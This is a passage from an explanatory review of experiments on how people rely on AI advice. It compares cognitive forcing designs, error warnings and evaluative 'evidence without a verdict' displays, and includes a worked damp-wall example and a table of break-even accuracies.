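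Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more correct advice. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people followed correct advice, but the figures in the table allow a rough estimate. The advice was correct for 75% of the meals, and following it meant choosing the right ingredient. People therefore followed correct advice about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 72%, of the time with the simple designs and 67% of the time with the forcing designs.

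Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). On average, they did not trust the forcing designs significantly less or want to use them significantly less. But when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Wright and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their convoy displays.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy demanding mental work, but the evidence for this is weak because it depends on the outcome measured. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the others, and only the first rise was significant. But the share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.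 The people with a high need for cognition were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

#### Warning people instead

A plain warning is a much simpler way to make people think. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to decide which of two colours was more common in images of invented tissue samples. An AI labelled each sample and got 10 of the 60 wrong. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong ones. Those told that 80% were correct followed 20%, and those told neither followed 29%. The groups made almost no mistakes when the AI was right, so the warning produced selective rejection without any explanation.

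The students could check every recommendation by looking at the picture, which is rarely so easy with a real AI system. The effect of a general warning about AI errors was also unreliable. In a second experiment, with 198 people, the warning reduced how often people followed wrong advice from about 30% to 17%. In a third, with 243 people, the rate was 35% without the warning and 32% with it, a difference that was not significant. People who did the task without AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

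A warning takes only one sentence, so it would be a useful comparison for more elaborate designs. Reingold and colleagues warned every group that the AI could be wrong, so the effect of their second model was in addition to any effect of the warning.

### Evidence without a verdict

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller describes ordinary explainable AI as "recommend and defend", because the system gives an answer and then justifies it. In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the user considers one or more hypotheses and the system presents evidence for and against each, without having to recommend any.

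A doctor who suspects one disease could ask the system what supports it, what counts against it and how it compares with another. The system gives no recommendation, so the doctor has to reach a judgement, and can see evidence against their first idea as well as for it. Miller does not propose this for every use. Recommendations may still be the best way to improve decisions that people make at scale.

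One way to build such a system is to calculate the weight of evidence that each finding provides for a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding makes no difference. If the findings are independent of one another once we know whether the hypothesis is true, we can add their weights. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies this method to skin images and shows the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

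*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach in experiments with people. Participants made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against each hypothesis than with a recommendation and its explanation, or with an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less. Underreliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation, but the gain in accuracy outweighed this in the task studied.

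In Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle task, people chose better with a recommendation than without one. A display without a recommendation requires people to weigh the evidence themselves, and they may do this worse than the system.

Users also have to be willing to weigh the options themselves. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The paper describes the approach as better suited to fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes have serious consequences and experts have time to explore the options.

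### One wrong recommendation in three displays

Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch on a ground-floor wall. The cause is a leaking pipe, but an AI system diagnoses rising damp, which is groundwater soaking up through the wall. The table shows how the system weighs four findings. The weights are base-2 logarithms, so +1 means a finding is twice as likely with rising damp as with a leak, and −1 means it is half as likely.

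| Finding | Weight of evidence for rising damp |
|---|---|
| The walls have no waterproof layer | +3 |
| The patch is at the base of the wall | +1 |
| The patch appeared within a week | −2 |
| The patch covers a single spot | −1 |

The weights add up to +1. If both causes seemed equally likely beforehand, rising damp is now twice as likely as a leak by the system's estimate.

A one-sided display recommends treatment for rising damp and gives the first two findings as reasons. Both are true, so a careful homeowner who checks them will find nothing wrong and will probably become more confident in the wrong repair.

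A two-sided display makes the same recommendation but adds the other two findings as reasons for doubt. These give the homeowner a reason to suspect a sudden source of water, and they can turn off the supply to see whether the patch dries out. But the display would also give reasons for doubt if rising damp were the cause. Some homeowners would then put off a repair they needed, while others might learn to skip the reasons for doubt in every explanation.

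A display without a verdict lists the four findings, two under each possible cause, and leaves the homeowner to decide. A homeowner who knows that rising damp usually develops slowly may give the sudden appearance more weight than the system did, and call a plumber. Without that knowledge, the homeowner may have to guess. If the display also shows the weights, anyone can add them up and work out the recommendation that the designer left out.

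### Comparing the designs

The break-even rule makes it possible to compare these designs even though the experiments used different tasks. The last column of the table gives the AI accuracies at which each design would improve people's decisions if the follow rates stayed the same.

| Design and comparison | Change for correct advice | Change for wrong advice | When accuracy improves |
|---|---|---|---|
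| Dual explanation instead of answer only (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*) | +7 points | −7 points | At any AI accuracy |
| Dual instead of one-sided explanation (same study) | −6 points | −11 points | AI right less than 64% of the time |
| Dual explanation instead of reasoning trace (same study) | −7 points | −7 points | AI right less than 49% of the time |
| Second model added to one-sided explanation (Reingold and colleagues) | Not reported separately | Significant fall | Unknown; no significant change in the study |
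| Counterargument at high trust, language-model test (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Not reported at high trust | −14 points | Unknown; accuracy rose in the study at high and low trust combined |
| Forcing instead of simple designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | About −5 points, calculated | −16 points | AI right less than about 79% of the time |
| Evidence instead of a recommendation (Le and colleagues) | Small fall | Probably a fall, since accuracy rose | Accuracy rose in the study |
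| Warning of a 20% error rate instead of no information (Vicente and Matute, first experiment) | Almost none | −16 points | At almost any AI accuracy |

The row for forcing designs uses the 19-point rise in right answers when the AI was wrong, because the task had more than two possible answers and people could reject the AI's wrong answer but still choose another wrong one.

Dual explanations easily pass the test when compared with no explanation, but they do less well when compared with the one-sided explanations that language models already give. If an AI were right 95% of the time, replacing one-sided explanations with dual ones would lower users' accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The change would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Wrong answers might be that harmful in a system that clears patients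 to go home, but probably not in one that recommends films.

The forcing designs have the same weakness. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only for the small share of decisions where they are likely to help.

Suppose a second model disagrees with the same AI in a tenth of cases, and the AI is right in only 60% of those. If people responded as they did in these experiments, using forcing only in those cases would raise accuracy on them by about 4.6 points, and switching from one-sided to dual explanations would raise it by about 0.7 points. People could handle the other cases as before, but they would get no extra help with mistakes that both models made.
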